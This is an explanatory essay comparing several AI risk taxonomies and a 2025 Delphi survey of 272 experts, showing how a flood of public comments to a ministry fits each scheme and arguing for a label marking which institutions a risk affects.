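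*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* divides large-scale harms more finely, into thirteen categories, to help policymakers set priorities and write rules. Democracy, governance, information and power are separate categories, so a single damaged election could belong in all four. The taxonomy lists the sources of risk separately from the risks. The main sources include gaps in knowledge, difficulty in recognising harm, and the unpredictable course of AI development. The taxonomy's definition of "systemic" is much broader than the legal definition in the EU's AI Act.

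The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a shared account of the scientific evidence. It divides AI risks into three broad groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use. Manipulation of public opinion falls under malicious use. The systemic group covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy. If widespread AI use led people to file more honest claims than a court could handle, that harm could fit the group's general description, but it has no heading of its own.

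### How the MIT AI Risk Repository merged the lists

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the existing taxonomies. They searched academic databases for them, asked their authors to suggest others, and copied each risk, as originally described, into a public database. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The team started with the existing classification that suited these risks best, then added or changed categories until every risk fit one.

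Slattery and colleagues classified every risk twice, once by cause and once by hazard. Some of the documents they drew on listed causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", while others listed particular hazards, such as faulty training data. A risk can fit both kinds of entry, because faulty data can harm people whether one company is to blame or several.

The AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven subject areas divided into 24 smaller ones. Readers can combine the two, for example to find every entry on unintentional discrimination after deployment.

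The list of domains still includes some causes. "Malicious actors and misuse" is one of the seven domains, although the causal taxonomy already records intent. "Competitive dynamics", one of the 24 subdomains, is also a cause. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery told Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company skips a safety test to beat a rival and its model then leaks medical records, the event could count as competitive dynamics, a loss of privacy, or both.

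The database also shows what earlier authors tended to leave out. On average, a document covered eight of the 24 areas, and none covered more than 19. Loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share enough facts to argue from a common basis, made up 1% of the entries and appeared in 16% of the documents. These numbers measure how often people have written about a risk, not how much it matters, and they depend on how finely each author divided the subject. An author might list five kinds of software fault and one kind of political damage even if both matter equally.

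### One flood of comments in five schemes

The ministry's 60,000 comments can show how much the choice of scheme matters. The table applies each scheme's definitions to two versions of the case, one in which real people send the comments and one in which a single company invents all the senders.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Real people, honest comments | One company, invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
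| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Cause | Structure | Misuse |
| Critch and Russell | Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Wilful indifference |
| Shelby and colleagues | Who or what suffers | Social system harm | Social system harm |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | How the harm arises | Systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Slattery and colleagues (domains) | Subject area | No clear match | Disinformation and influence at scale |

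Only Shelby and colleagues' scheme classifies both cases the same way, because it sorts them by what the flood damages rather than by who started it. This is useful to the ministry, which has to deal with the backlog in either case, while the other schemes are more useful to someone deciding whether to prosecute.

Some of the answers are debatable. The invented comments could count as criminal use of AI instead of wilful indifference, since impersonation is often a crime. In Critch and Russell's scheme, a delay at one ministry may also be too small to qualify.

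The missing match in the last row is more significant. Slattery and colleagues define "governance failure" as the failure of laws and oversight to keep pace with AI, which doesn't include AI making it harder to govern. A new AI law might fix that failure, but it wouldn't help a ministry that needs more staff to read its mail. "Disinformation" doesn't fit because the comments are sincere, and "loss of consensus reality" doesn't fit because its definition requires AI-generated misinformation. Under the causal taxonomy, the flood of sincere comments would count as human, unintentional and after deployment, but so would a driver's trust in a faulty navigation app.

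### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 areas in the MIT taxonomy, to find out which risks deserve the most attention. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

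Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. One expert on discrimination gave 70 points to "substantial" harm (the middle level), 30 to "severe" harm (the next level up), and none to "catastrophic" harm.

The experts did this for two futures. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible and affordable efforts to reduce those risks. The study did not define those efforts, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

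The experts gave power centralisation an average 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual, with a 95% interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. With pragmatic mitigations, their average estimate was 11% for power centralisation and between 5% and 10% for each of fraud, discrimination and loss of consensus reality.

All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, whether or not they specialised in them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Disinformation and influence was chosen by 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality was chosen by 21.6%, although earlier taxonomies seldom mentioned it.

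The 18.0% figure needs careful reading. It comes from the 80 experts who said they knew about power centralisation, and people who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than others. An average can also conceal disagreement. If 60 of the 80 gave a 5% chance and the other 20 gave 57%, the average would be

(60 × 5 + 20 × 57) / 80 = 18%

although nobody believed that the chance was close to 18%. These numbers are invented, but Saeri and colleagues do report sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, and name power centralisation as one of the risks on which experts differed more.

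The category is also broad. Its full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition includes rising inequality. The 18.0% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will produce a dictatorship, because an expert might expect a few companies to take most of the profits from AI while elections continue as before.

Experts on extreme risks often give those risks higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 have ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But those tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the gap doesn't show which group is better calibrated.

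### Comparing deaths, dollars and democracy

Saeri and colleagues needed one severity scale for harms ranging from insults to wars, so they adapted a table with ten types of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
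| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The table puts an authoritarian takeover on the same level as a $100 million loss, which a large company could absorb. Few citizens would consider the two equally severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in, which is at the top level, might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to one million. They suggest a separate study to agree on a better scale.

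Fraud shows how much a harm's rating depends on the thresholds. At the FBI's 2025 rate, AI-related losses would come to about $4.5 billion in five years, which counts as severe. At the Consumer Federation of America's higher rate, they would come to $31.5 billion, which fits no level because the scale jumps from $10 billion to $100 billion. All the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, with or without AI, would reach $104.5 billion in five years and count as catastrophic, the same level as the permanent loss of democracy worldwide.

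The gap exists because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts.

When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest severity level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic for its financial losses alone. This makes it hard to compare fraud with loss of consensus reality, since experts may have been thinking about bank losses for one and civil war for the other.

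The average severity scores have a similar problem. The five highest-ranked risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close for their order to mean much. The expert who gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm and 30 for severe harm implied a score of

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3

which is not far below the top five, even though that expert saw no chance of catastrophe. For institutions, the study is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how much damage to expect.

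### Objections to the categories

Critics of taxonomies point out that their categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues accept that disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions are linked, although they chose the MIT list partly because its designers wanted each risk to fit only one category.

Overlap does little harm in a checklist, where the worst result is that someone considers the same danger twice. It matters a great deal when people combine probabilities. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

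1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

or 85%. If all 18 categories described the same catastrophe from different angles, it would be 10%. The study did not estimate this combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

Another complaint is that "structural" fits nearly everything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example, a fatal crash in 2018, supports this. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that a jerky ride would make the car look bad. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash was an accident with structural causes, as are most accidents at companies with competitors.

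This is a problem only if "structural" has to be a separate category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call it a perspective, to be used alongside accident and misuse. Asking whether one person could have prevented the harm by behaving differently can still show where structure matters most. If one engineer had refused to switch off the brakes, a colleague under the same pressure might have done it, but management could have prevented the crash with a firm rule. Structure matters more in the flood of honest comments, which no single person could have prevented.

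People also suspect that risk lists reflect their makers' interests. Weidinger worked for an AI developer, and Hendrycks runs an organisation that campaigns about catastrophic risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who both studied politics, concluded that the field needed more social scientists. These backgrounds don't make their categories wrong, since a political scientist may be the first to notice a political problem. But a developer will naturally list the harms it can test for, and a list limited to catastrophes leaves out problems such as slow courts.

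Combining many lists doesn't remove this bias if most of their authors share it. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts who stated their region came from Europe or North America. The severity scale also had no place for harm to AI systems, so the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low scores that it was unimportant. The study may also have lacked a suitable category for overloaded institutions. One expert raised the problem of public consultations in which some participants can multiply their voices thousands of times, but did so in a comment on loss of consensus reality, perhaps because no other category was closer.

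### What a sociopolitical category adds

Most of the seven failure modes that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe have a counterpart among the 24 areas of the MIT taxonomy. Power concentration is almost the same as power centralisation. Unauditable authority overlaps with lack of transparency, which includes difficulty holding anyone accountable. Belief reinforcement and the epistemic flood resemble loss of consensus reality, although belief reinforcement can also occur when an agreeable chatbot hardens someone's views with true but one-sided facts. Belief homogenisation appears briefly, as culture becoming more uniform, in the area on the devaluation of human work.

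The MIT list has no close counterpart to congested bureaucracy, in which institutions receive more than they can process, or to normative centralisation, in which governments import a developer's values with its model. Both are cases in which existing safeguards are least likely to help.

Grouping the seven together in a sociopolitical category would also be useful because it would put risks to the same institution in one place. A justice minister who consulted the MIT list would find risks to the courts under misinformation, malicious use, socioeconomic harm and system failures. These risks have different causes, but they can all affect the same judges, and she has one budget for dealing with them.

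It would also suggest different remedies. Saeri and colleagues found that experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for nearly every risk. But MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that safeguards on models alone may not be enough for problems such as market concentration, which may also need competition policy and labour protections. Remedies could also include court staffing and better ways to consult the public.

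A separate category for sociopolitical risk would create more overlap. Adding it to the MIT taxonomy as an eighth domain would mean either moving power centralisation into it or counting power centralisation twice. Fraud would also be hard to place, because scam calls harm individuals but become a sociopolitical harm if they lead enough people to stop answering calls from the tax office.

A label that can apply to any entry would work better. The database already records the cause and subject of each risk, and it could also record which institution the risk affects and at what stage. Voice-cloning fraud would stay under fraud, with a note that it can make official phone calls less useful. An entry for AI-written appeals would name the courts and the processing stage. Entries with no plausible effect on an institution would have no label, which would address the concern that the category covers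 everything.
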